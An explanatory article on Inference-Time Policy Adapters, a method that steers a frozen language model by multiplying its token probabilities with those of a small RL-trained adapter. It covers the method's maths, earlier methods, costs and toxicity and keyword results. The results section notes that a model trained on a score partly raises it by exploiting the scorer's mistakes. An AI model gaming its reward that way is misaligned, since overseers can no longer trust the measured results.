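# Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA): steering frozen large language models with small RL-trained policies

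## Why steer a language model without changing its weights

Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA) is a method for steering what a large language model writes without changing its weights. A much smaller language model, the adapter, runs beside the large one, and the system multiplies the two models' probabilities to choose each next piece of text. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) first adjusts the adapter so that the combined output does well on a goal the user has chosen, such as avoiding insults. Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, a paper for the EMNLP conference on natural language processing in Singapore that December. The seventeen authors, including Yejin Choi, worked at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and the University of Southern California.

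IPA's adapter is a complete language model, although in much of machine learning the word means a few extra layers that engineers insert into a model. The larger model, called the base model, stays frozen, meaning that its weights (the billions of numbers set by its original training) never change.

### Generating text one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, the OpenAI model of 2019 on which researchers ran much of the work described here, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

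$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Three candidate tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 thus get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The system samples one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Most systems trim the list before sampling. Nucleus sampling, for instance, keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9, and drops the unreliable tail. The probability of a whole continuation *y* after a prompt *x* is the product of its token probabilities, $p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$.

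Because $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its probability by about 2.7 before renormalisation. Adding two models' logits therefore multiplies their probabilities, again before renormalisation.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy if the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, and this is what "policy" means in IPA's name. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a pretrained model as the starting policy and trained it further.

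### Rewards and the KL penalty

Pretraining makes a language model imitate its source text, including the abuse and falsehoods in it. People who want different output often find it easier to judge a finished text than to write thousands of good examples. A reward function expresses that judgement as a number. It can be a few lines of code that check whether a sentence contains certain words, or a classifier such as Google's Perspective API, which scores how rude or disrespectful a comment is. It can also be a model of human preferences. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four continuations at a time, asked them to pick the best, and trained a network to predict their choices.

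The reward function scores only the complete text, so the score doesn't show which token caused a low score. Ordinary gradient training also can't backpropagate through randomly sampled tokens. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems. The model generates many texts, the reward function scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Over many rounds, this raises the expected reward.

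Training a model only to maximize reward ruins it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if a single text has the highest reward, the best possible policy puts all its probability on that text. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even with a flawless reward function. In practice, the output can also be incoherent. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model only for positive sentiment, it continued a love story with "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

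The usual remedy is to charge the policy for drifting. With $\pi_0$ as the original model and $\pi$ as the one in training, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as $\pi$ favours texts that $\pi_0$ considers unlikely. The coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty counts. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the output varied, and it keeps the policy within the range of texts where the reward model is still valid. In their style tasks, it also served as part of the goal, because they asked people to judge style and relied on the KL term for coherence.

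This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective gives $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So a text whose reward is higher by β gains a factor of *e* in its odds. A tiny β brings back the collapse, and a huge one leaves the original model as it was.

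Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Their reading separates the choice of target from the means of reaching it. One can either train the weights until the model approximates $\pi^*$, or leave $\pi_0$ alone and change the generation procedure so that the samples resemble draws from $\pi^*$. The crudest way to do the second is to throw away bad texts and try again. Fine-tuning and decoding-time control (methods that intervene while a model generates) are then two ways of approximating the same target. The result is still in use, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which simulates reinforcement learning for agents with closed models, includes a proof of it.

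The ideal tuned model is thus a product of the untouched model and a correction. The trouble is that the correction applies to whole texts, while a generator has to choose its tokens one at a time, before it is known how the text will end. Anyone who wants to steer from outside needs some token-by-token substitute for the correction. (Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary; it gives little help in choosing β, for one thing.)

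### What stood in the way in 2023

Prompting was the easiest way to change a model's behaviour, but it gave limited control, and small changes of wording could change the result. When Lu and colleagues instructed GPT-3 to write a sentence using given keywords in a given order, the output met those requirements about 37 percent of the time. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt raised that to only about 46 percent.

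Fine-tuning, which means further training on new data, was stronger but more expensive. The IPA abstract calls it "extremely costly" for GPT-3, though the paper reports a cost of only $156.82 for supervised fine-tuning on the keyword task. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Legacy Pricing*, an undated list, puts training of the largest GPT-3 model at $84 per compute hour. A university laboratory could afford a run or two. Reinforcement learning is harder to afford because it requires generating text, scoring it and updating the model over thousands of steps, each involving a model of 175 billion parameters.

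Lack of access to the weights was the harder obstacle. OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3 or GPT-4. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it declined to disclose even GPT-4's size, architecture or training method, citing competition and safety. Customers could buy supervised fine-tuning of some GPT-3 models as a service, but they could not run their own algorithms on the weights. Lighter forms of fine-tuning such as LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, did not help because they still require the model's internal activations and gradients.

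Outsiders could still collect a large model's outputs and train a smaller model to assign them high probability. This method, called distillation, trains the small model to imitate the large one without access to the large one's weights. Lu and colleagues spent $28.59 on GPT-3 outputs for this purpose in the keyword task.

These conditions were specific to their time. OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the second half of 2023, and its *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* lists a price of $2.40 for three passes over a 100,000-token file. Fine-tuning of GPT-4o followed in August 2024 at $25 per million training tokens, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). A note dated May 8, 2026 on the same page announced that OpenAI was winding down the fine-tuning platform and had closed it to new users. The "GPT-3" in the IPA experiments, text-davinci-003,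 is no longer available. *PSA*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, lists it among the models due to be shut down on January 4, 2024, a month after the conference.

### PPLM, GeDi and DExperts

By 2023 researchers had several ways of steering a frozen model during generation. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), attached a small classifier for the desired topic or tone, sometimes just a word list. Before each token, PPLM computes how to change the base model's stored activations so that the classifier scores the passage higher, shifts them in that direction in 3 to 10 small updates, and then samples. The base model needs no training, but PPLM requires full access to its internals, and the extra passes make it very slow.

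*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) instead adjusts the base model's output probabilities. It uses a small, 345-million-parameter language model trained on texts with class labels such as "positive" and "negative". At each step, the small model runs once with the wanted label and once with the unwanted one. For every candidate token, Bayes' rule combines the two results into a probability that the text belongs to the wanted class. GeDi multiplies the base model's probabilities by a power of this probability. Two passes of the small model cover all the candidates, while an ordinary classifier would need a separate pass for each of tens of thousands. The method requires labelled classes of text and a tokenization that both models share.

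The closest ancestor of IPA is DExperts, which has Lu and Choi among its authors. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one small model on desirable text (the expert) and another on undesirable text (the anti-expert), then added the difference of their logits to the base model's:

$$\tilde{P} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \tilde{P} \propto P \left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{\alpha}$$

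Here α is the strength of the steering. The subtraction cancels whatever the two small models have in common, such as the style of online comments, and leaves the difference in toxicity. Liu and colleagues call this a product of experts, because a token scores well only if the base model and the expert give it a high probability and the anti-expert gives it a low one. They trained the small models on about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million harmless ones, but about 650 comments and three minutes of fine-tuning already had a clear effect. Since DExperts uses only the base model's output, they could also apply it to a small GPT-3 model through OpenAI's API. DExperts has to run two extra models at every step, and it needs a collection of good and bad examples for each new goal. If a goal exists only as a score or as a rule in a program, someone must first turn it into such a collection.

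Two groups timed these methods, Krause and colleagues on GPT-2 XL and Lu and colleagues on the smaller GPT-2 Large:

| Method | Seconds per token (Krause and colleagues) | Seconds per sentence (Lu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.060 | 0.03 |
| PPLM | 3.116 | 23.7 |
| GeDi | 0.095 | 0.78 |
| DExperts | – | 0.12 |
| IPA | – | 0.08 |

PPLM is by far the slowest in both columns, but the ratios are less trustworthy. GeDi takes 1.6 times as long as the base model in its inventors' test and 26 times as long in the other, so speed probably depends a good deal on implementation.

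### Reinforcement learning, and the gap between the two lines

The other line of work changed the model's weights. Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. By 2022 others had applied PPO to a 175-billion-parameter model. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) objected that such methods rely on additional models to stabilize training, which often doubles the number of parameters to learn. Their algorithm, also called Quark, avoids the additional models by sorting samples by reward and then using ordinary language-model training with a KL penalty. Seven of the eight Quark authors later co-wrote the IPA paper.

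The Quark paper also gave evidence that steering from outside was the weaker option. On prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, GPT-2 with DExperts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries 12.8 percent of the time, compared with 4.4 percent after PPO and 3.5 percent after Quark. That comparison favours reinforcement learning more than it should, because Perspective API both provided the training reward and scored the test outputs, while the DExperts models had learned from human-labelled comments and never trained against that score. Human raters saw a smaller difference. They judged Quark's text less toxic in 14 percent of pairs and DExperts' text less toxic in 10 percent, and had no preference in the rest.

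In the IPA paper, Lu and colleagues describe shortcomings in every existing approach. Some decoding methods, such as the group's own NeuroLogic, served only one kind of task. NeuroLogic was a search procedure for getting required keywords into a sentence. Other methods required domain-specific knowledge, ran too slowly, or performed worse than direct reinforcement learning. Not all of these criticisms apply to every method. DExperts, for example, was fast and worked through an interface. Reinforcement learning could pursue any goal that a reward function could express, but only for people who had the model's weights and could afford to update them.

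IPA combines decoding-time steering with reinforcement learning by training only a small model. It multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by those of the small model, much as DExperts combines models. Reinforcement learning scores the text that the combined models produce, but updates only the small one. IPA still needs the base model's next-token probabilities to generate text. OpenAI did not provide these for GPT-4, the model that the authors cite as impossible for most people to fine-tune, so IPA could not steer it either.

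## How the adapter is combined with the large model and trained

At every step, Lu and colleagues multiply the base model's and the adapter's probabilities for each token and rescale the products so that they add up to one. They call the resulting distribution the tailored policy:

$$p_{\text{tailored}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\; p_{\text{adapter}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

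*Z* is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary. The system then samples from the tailored policy as it would from a single model.

### Multiplying instead of averaging

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and token A would begin an insult. The base model favours A, and the adapter has learned to avoid it:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
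| Adapter | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Product, rescaled | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Equal average | 0.275 | 0.40 | 0.325 |

The raw products are 0.025, 0.15 and 0.09, and dividing each by their sum, 0.265, gives the third row. Multiplication lowers A's probability to about 0.09. An equal average would leave it at 0.275, and could not lower it below 0.25 even if the adapter gave A no probability. Likewise, if the adapter gives a high probability to a token that makes no sense in context, the base model's low probability keeps the product low, which limits the damage from the small model's weaker command of language.

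*Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Large Models* (2024), a survey, misprints the IPA rule as a weighted average, $\alpha\, p_{\text{base}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{adapter}}$. IPA has no α, and averaging would be a different method, in which neither model could rule out a token by giving it a near-zero probability.

*Z* differs from step to step. Computing it takes one sum over the vocabulary, whereas the *Z* in the ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective would need a sum over every possible text. But the tailored policy's probability for a whole text is the product of the two models' probabilities divided by the *Z* values from every step, and those values differ between texts. Two models that would combine well as scorers of whole texts may therefore combine less well token by token. IPA addresses this by training the adapter inside the combination, so that the reward reflects the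 text the stepwise product generates.

### What an untrained adapter does

An adapter that gave every token the same probability would be a neutral starting point, because it would multiply the whole base distribution by one constant, which the rescaling would cancel. IPA's adapters instead start as pretrained language models, whose distributions are far from uniform.

In the extreme case the adapter is identical to the base model, and the product squares each probability. The distribution (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) becomes about (0.66, 0.24, 0.11). Squaring probabilities is the same as doubling logits, which is also what sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does. (Temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax, and values below one favour the likeliest tokens.)

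Lu and colleagues came close to this case when they steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic text using an adapter that also started as GPT-2 Large. Before any reinforcement learning, the tailored policy should have behaved much like GPT-2 at half the usual temperature. This is inferred from the formula, since the paper doesn't test an untrained adapter. Sharper sampling produces more predictable text, which tends to score better on automatic measures of fluency. Because the samples vary less, it may also lower the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. Training can undo the sharpening by flattening the adapter's distribution, but the method doesn't ensure that it will. Running GPT-2 with an untrained adapter, or by itself at temperature 0.5, would have shown how much of the change came from the reward.

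### Two exponents fixed at one

A more general rule would raise each model's probabilities to a power before multiplying them, $p_{\text{base}}^{\,a}\, p_{\text{adapter}}^{\,b}$. DExperts has a strength setting of this kind, but IPA fixes both exponents at one.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, studied what happens when such exponents are free. SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", a product of experts whose exponents can take any value, including negative ones, which turn a model's preferences upside down. In one experiment they pooled four small language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. One model wrote up to 200 candidate answers per problem, all four scored each answer by its average log-probability per token, and a weighted sum of the scores decided which answer to give. The team tuned the weights on 200 problems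 and tested them on the other 1,119:

| Model that writes the answers | Accuracy alone (%) | All weights at one (%) | Tuned weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 84.3 |

The last column gives results for picking the top-scoring answer. Sampling answers in proportion to their pooled score instead lowers results by 0.4 to 2.6 points. Tuning helped most when a weak model generated the answers. When Gemma generated them, the tuned weights were 34 for Phi, the strongest of the four models, and almost zero for Gemma. When Phi generated them, all four weights were similar in size, and tuning gained nothing over setting them to one.

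Wang and colleagues chose among finished answers, while IPA multiplies the two models' probabilities at every token, so their percentages don't carry over. IPA's training also does some of what tuning the exponents would do. Raising the adapter's distribution to a power and rescaling it gives another distribution, which reinforcement learning can reach by making the adapter's logits larger or smaller. But that only fits the adapter to the model it trained with. If someone then attaches it to a different base model, as Lu and colleagues do with GPT-3, the balance between the two may be wrong, and tuning the two exponents would be easy to try.

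### Training inside the product

Training follows the usual cycle of writing, scoring and updating, except that the tailored policy writes the texts and only the adapter's weights change. Because the tailored policy is a softmax over the sum of the two models' logits, the effect of changing one adapter logit has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_{\text{tailored}}(v)}{\partial z^{\text{adapter}}_u} = \mathbb{1}[u = v] - p_{\text{tailored}}(u)$$

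The symbol $\mathbb{1}[u=v]$ is one if *u* and *v* are the same token and zero otherwise. To make token B more likely in the example above, training raises the adapter's logit for B in proportion to 0.43 (1 − 0.57) and lowers the logits for A and C in proportion to 0.09 and 0.34. The base model appears in this expression only through the combined probabilities, so training needs its outputs but no gradients from its interior. Where the combination already produces the right token almost every time, these changes are close to zero, so the adapter relearns little of what the base model can already do.

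Any reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a policy on its own samples can do the updating. Lu and colleagues tried PPO, a relative of it called NLPO, and their own Quark on the toxicity task, with similar results. They used Quark for the main experiments. It works as follows:

1. The current model writes a continuation for every training prompt. The reward function scores each one, and the scored texts go into a pool.
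2. The algorithm sorts the pool by reward and cuts it into equal parts. Each part has its own reward token, an artificial token that marks how good its texts are.
3. The model trains on texts from every part with the matching reward token in front. The training is ordinary next-token prediction plus a KL penalty.
4. The model writes new continuations with the token for the best part in front. These join the pool, and the process returns to step 2.

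After training, the user always puts the best part's token in front. In the Quark paper, Lu and colleagues divided the pool into five parts for toxicity. The update uses only the ranking of the rewards, not their size, so one extreme score can't destabilize training. PPO handles variation in reward size by subtracting a baseline that an additional model has to learn. Because the ranking is relative to the rest of the pool, a text that was once in the best fifth can fall into a lower one as the pool improves, and the standard rises automatically. Bad texts stay useful because the model learns to associate them with a token that the user won't use after training.

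Ziegler and colleagues estimated the KL divergence from the sampled text and subtracted it from the reward. Quark instead computes it exactly at each token, over the whole vocabulary, and in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$, where $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the one in training. In this direction the penalty is highest when the new model gives little probability to a token that was likely under the original, which is what a veto does. In the three-token example, the divergence between the base distribution and the product is 0.54. At the coefficient of 0.05 that IPA uses for toxicity, the penalty is about 0.03, while the log-probability of token B rises by 0.63, so the penalty does little to discourage vetoes.

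The IPA paper does not specify which distribution the KL penalty treats as the original. If one puts the tailored policy into Quark's algorithm, the original is the tailored policy at the start of training, and the penalty would then preserve the initial sharpening rather than correct it. The paper also doesn't describe where the reward tokens go. Presumably only the adapter receives them, since the frozen model was not trained on them.

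For toxicity, the adapter had 774 million parameters and trained for 18,000 steps on batches of 64 texts, with a learning rate of 0.00001. Lu and colleagues chose the number of steps and the KL coefficient by searching over ranges, from 10,000 to 20,000 steps and from 0 to 0.3. The settings for the five tasks were:

| Task | Adapter starts as | Steps | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxic text | GPT-2 Large | 18,000 | 0.05 |
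| Using keywords in a set order | GPT-2 Large | 14,000 | 0.01 |
| Continuing news articles | GPT-2 Large | 50,000 | 0.05 |
| Replying safely in dialogue | Blenderbot 1B | 15,000 | 0.1 |
| Keeping dialogue true to given facts | Blenderbot 1B | 12,500 | 0.1 |

All the training took about 3,000 GPU-hours on eight Quadro RTX 8000 cards, or a little over two weeks if all eight ran continuously. A university group could manage that, though it is not a trivial amount. The adapter is not always small relative to its base model. In the toxicity test with GPT-2, the two are the same size, and in a supplementary test, Lu and colleagues steered the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model with an adapter initialized from the 7-billion-parameter version.

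### Replacing the base model during training

Sampling from the tailored policy requires a pass through the base model for every token of every training text. This would have been too expensive with GPT-3, so Lu and colleagues trained the adapter with an approximate policy, a smaller model that imitates the base model. They combined the adapter with the real base model only after training.

They obtained the approximate policy either by taking a smaller model of the same family or by distilling the large model. Taking a smaller model, such as an ordinary GPT-2 for GPT-3 or the 1-billion-parameter Blenderbot for the 3-billion one, is easier, and it works if that model already responds to prompts in roughly the way the large one does. For the keyword task it didn't, because an ordinary GPT-2 can't follow an instruction to use certain words in a certain order. They therefore distilled GPT-3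 into GPT-2 XL, using GPT-3's responses to the training prompts. They did the same for toxicity to compare the two approaches. An adapter for GPT-3 is called IPA⁻ if it was trained with an ordinary GPT-2 and IPA* if it was trained with the distilled copy.

IPA⁻ doesn't involve GPT-3 until inference. In the toxicity task, it attaches the adapter already trained for GPT-2 to GPT-3. In both versions, the adapter can learn to correct the wrong model. Suppose the approximate policy gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.35. Multiplying by the same adapter as before gives token A a probability of 0.025, and training may well stop pushing it lower. With the real base model, which gives A a much higher probability to begin with, the result is 0.09. Distillation narrows such gaps but can't close them, because the copy is trained on sampled texts instead of the full probabilities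 behind them and has far fewer parameters.

### What it takes to run IPA

IPA runs a second model alongside the base model. In the timing test on GPT-2 Large, this raised the time per sentence from 0.03 to 0.08 seconds. The adapter was as large as the base model in that test, so the two passes account for 0.06 seconds and the rest is overhead. A 774-million-parameter adapter would add less than half a percent to the computation of a 175-billion-parameter model, but Lu and colleagues did not time that case. When the large model is accessed through an API, computation may not be the bottleneck, because the next token depends on the adapter and a straightforward implementation has to send a new request for every token.

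The formula also requires the base model's probabilities over the entire vocabulary, but in late 2022 OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. The IPA paper does not explain how the team multiplied these by an adapter distribution over some 50,000 tokens. If they dropped every token outside the list, the adapter could reorder the base model's top five tokens but never introduce another, and the cut would further sharpen the output distribution. Alternatively, since OpenAI lets customers raise or lower the scores of individual tokens, the team could have sent the adapter's log-probabilities as score adjustments, which would in principle form the product on OpenAI's servers.

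Access to log-probabilities has since widened and narrowed again. OpenAI at first withheld them for GPT-4 but later added them to its chat interface, and code posted in the OpenAI forum thread *Is there a way to receive the top_p probabilities?* retrieves up to 20 alternatives per token from GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its example and notes that the available settings differ between models, "particularly for newer reasoning models". For the GPT-5 series, a post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a similar request from Jiri_Podivin, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*. A reply there confirmed that Gemini did not yet offer log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface, but this does not establish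 whether Google's own interface provides them.

IPA cannot be used with models that have such restrictions, as was the case with GPT-4. Downloadable models don't have them, because whoever runs the model can access every logit. But that person can also fine-tune the model, so the only remaining reason to use IPA is its lower cost.

The two models must also divide text into the same tokens, because the formula multiplies each token's probabilities under the two models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have nearly the same vocabulary, and the two sizes of LLaMA share one, but a GPT-2 adapter could not steer LLaMA.

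Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, offer a way around this. Their method, ByteSampler, makes an ordinary model predict the next byte, which has only 256 possible values, instead of the next token. This is difficult because the same letters can belong to different tokens. After "hypot", a model might be in the middle of one long token or between two short ones. ByteSampler keeps track of every token sequence that the tokenizer could produce for the text so far. For each possible next byte, it adds up the probabilities of the sequences that continue with that byte, which gives a distribution over the next byte. It works with tokenizers based on byte-pair encoding, the most common kind. The conversion reduces accuracy only slightly. On English text, a 1-billion-parameter model needed 0.87 bits to predict each character after conversion,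 compared with 0.85 before.

Models converted to predict bytes share a vocabulary, so their outputs can be combined even if their original tokenizers differ. Hayase and colleagues used this to steer Llama 3.1 8B with proxy-tuning, which takes the difference between the outputs of a small tuned model and its untuned version and adds it to the large model's output. With 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models as the small pair, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.3 to 76.6 percent, although the small tuned model scored only 51.9 percent by itself. Generation is slower because the models must take a step for each byte, and English text has about 4.5 characters per token. They did not try IPA. It would multiply and rescale the probabilities at every byte instead of every token, so an adapter trained on tokens might need to be retrained.

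## What the five experiments found

In 2023, Lu and colleagues tested IPA on five writing tasks. On all five, it did much better than the base model alone on the main automatic measures. As before, "GPT-3" refers to text-davinci-003, a version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

A model trained to raise a score will usually raise it, partly by doing the task better and partly by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. In all five tasks, at least one of the headline measures was also part of the training reward. The last column below lists the measures that training did not directly optimise:

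| Task and data | Base model | Reward | Checks outside the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxic text (RealToxicityPrompts) | GPT-2 Large, GPT-3 | Perspective API score | Perplexity, diversity; human raters for GPT-3 |
| Using keywords in order (CommonGen) | GPT-3, LLaMA-13B | Keyword coverage × fluency | Human raters for GPT-3 |
| Continuing news articles (XSum) | GPT-2 XL, GPT-3 | Diversity × coherence × AI-text detector | MAUVE, human raters |
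| Replying safely (DiaSafety) | Blenderbot 3B | Safety classifier × coherence × engagingness | Human raters |
| Keeping to given facts (FaithDial) | Blenderbot 3B | Faithfulness critic × coherence × engagingness | Overlap with the source text |

### Toxic text

RealToxicityPrompts contains 100,000 text openings chosen because they tend to draw offensive continuations from language models. Lu and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt and used Perspective API to score the toxicity of each from 0 to 1. They averaged the highest score from each prompt and also counted how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower, and therefore better, when GPT-2 XL assigns the text a higher probability.

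| System | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0 | 11.3 |
| GPT-2 with DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8 | 32.4 |
| GPT-2 tuned with PPO | 0.218 | 4.4 | 14.3 |
| GPT-2 tuned with Quark | 0.196 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-2 with IPA | 0.138 | 3.1 | 11.9 |
| GPT-3 | 0.275 | 19.7 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3 with ten examples in the prompt | 0.208 | 14.5 | 17.8 |
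| GPT-3 fine-tuned on non-toxic text | 0.254 | 17.6 | 20.2 |
| GPT-3 with DExperts | 0.223 | 11.2 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3 with IPA⁻ | 0.150 | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3 with IPA* | 0.101 | 2.8 | 12.7 |

It is odd that IPA beats Quark here, since both used the same algorithm and reward, and Quark could change GPT-2's own weights. The choice of algorithm doesn't explain the result, because adapters trained with PPO and NLPO reached 0.125 and 0.136. IPA may do better because it runs two GPT-2 Large models at once, which doubles the parameters. It may also help that multiplying the output distributions of two similar models sharpens them.

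The scorer may also have changed since the 2022 Quark paper, which supplied the GPT-2 baseline figures. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Jigsaw unit, which runs Perspective, retrained its model without keeping a public record of versions. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by a net 49 percent. If part of that shift came between the two papers, IPA was scored more leniently than Quark, but the shift may equally have come before both. The GPT-3 rows are probably less affected, because only the GPT-2 baselines were carried over.

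The more useful result in those rows is that the IPA⁻ adapter nearly halved GPT-3's average maximum toxicity, even though it had trained only with GPT-2. Training with a distilled copy of GPT-3 lowered toxicity further. Lu and colleagues also tested IPA⁻ adapters ranging in size from a distilled GPT-2 to GPT-2 XL, and report that even the smallest performed comparably, although GPT-3 is about 1,000 times larger. That is plausible for this task, because avoiding insults mostly means rejecting certain words, which doesn't take a large model.

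IPA⁻ also brought perplexity slightly below that of GPT-3 alone. This is weaker evidence of fluency than it seems, because sharpening alone can lower perplexity, and GPT-2 XL, the model used to measure it, comes from the same family as the adapter. For GPT-2, diversity measured by distinct word pairs fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.80, the same value as after PPO or Quark.

Human raters compared GPT-3's output with and without IPA on 100 prompts. They judged the IPA* text less toxic in 18 percent of pairs and the plain GPT-3 text less toxic in 5 percent, with no preference in the other 77 percent. For IPA⁻ the split was 17 to 9. If each prompt counts as one vote, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 5 about once in 100 tries, and one at least as uneven as 17 to 9 about once in six. The ratings therefore support the claim that IPA* reduces toxicity but don't settle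 whether IPA⁻ does. When raters compared IPA⁻ with fine-tuned GPT-3, they judged IPA⁻ less toxic in 13 percent of pairs and more toxic in 12 percent. They rated IPA* equal to GPT-3 at staying on topic and slightly more fluent.

The effect looks smaller in human ratings partly because the automatic measure takes the worst of 25 continuations. Most single continuations from GPT-3 are already harmless, so raters who compare one pair at a time will often find neither more harmful than the other.

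### Keywords in a set order

In CommonGen, the model has to write a sentence that uses a short list of everyday concepts. Lu and colleagues made this harder by requiring these keywords to appear in the order given. Coverage is the percentage of sentences that contain every keyword in the right order. A simple rule can check this, so the adapter can't raise its coverage score by exploiting a classifier's errors. The fluency score comes from a classifier trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Human raters scored 100 sentences from each system on a three-point scale.

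| System | Coverage (%) | Fluency | Overall human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 37.0 | 94.9 | 2.60 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 72.9 | 74.0 | 2.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.2 | 95.9 | 2.90 |
| GPT-4 | 84.8 | 95.5 | 2.96 |
| GPT-3 with IPA* | 88.5 | 92.6 | 2.88 |

This is the strongest of the five results, because the measure is exact and the gain is large. The raters confirmed that IPA* improved on plain GPT-3, but they preferred GPT-4 and rated GPT-3.5 about the same as IPA*. The abstract's claim that IPA sometimes beats GPT-4 therefore rests on coverage in this one task.

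The fine-tuned model's low fluency is strange, because it had trained on sentences written by people. It probably started from a different model than the one IPA steered. The price list in OpenAI's *Deprecations* includes fine-tuning for ada, babbage, curie and davinci, but not for text-davinci-003, so the baseline was probably davinci, which lacks the instruction training of the model that IPA steered. The same may be true of the fine-tuned GPT-3 in the toxicity test, so neither comparison cleanly separates the effect of the method from that of the starting model.

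Lu and colleagues also don't report an important control, the performance of the adapter and GPT-2 XL without GPT-3. They trained the adapter on top of GPT-2 XL, which they had distilled from GPT-3. If these two small models alone reached 80 percent coverage, GPT-3 would be adding little beyond polish.

The test with LLaMA-13B has the same gap. IPA raised coverage from 28.7 to 81.5 percent and left fluency unchanged at about 90, but the adapter was LLaMA-7B, more than half the size of the base model. A team able to train a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning could also have tried using it alone, and the paper doesn't test this. The result shows that IPA works outside the GPT family, but it is little evidence of whether a small adapter would be enough there.

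Lu and colleagues compare the $28.59 cost of GPT-3's outputs with $156.82 for fine-tuning GPT-3. At the listed price of $20 per million tokens, $28.59 covers about 1.4 million tokens of text, but not the cost of distilling those outputs into GPT-2 XL or training the adapter. Allocating the paper's 3,000 GPU-hours in proportion to training steps gives a rough estimate of 380 for the keyword adapter. On that estimate, the $128 saving disappears if a GPU-hour costs more than about 33 cents. The phrase "a fraction of the cost" is true only of the OpenAI bill, although a laboratory that already owns idle GPUs might reasonably ignore the cost of using them.

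### News articles

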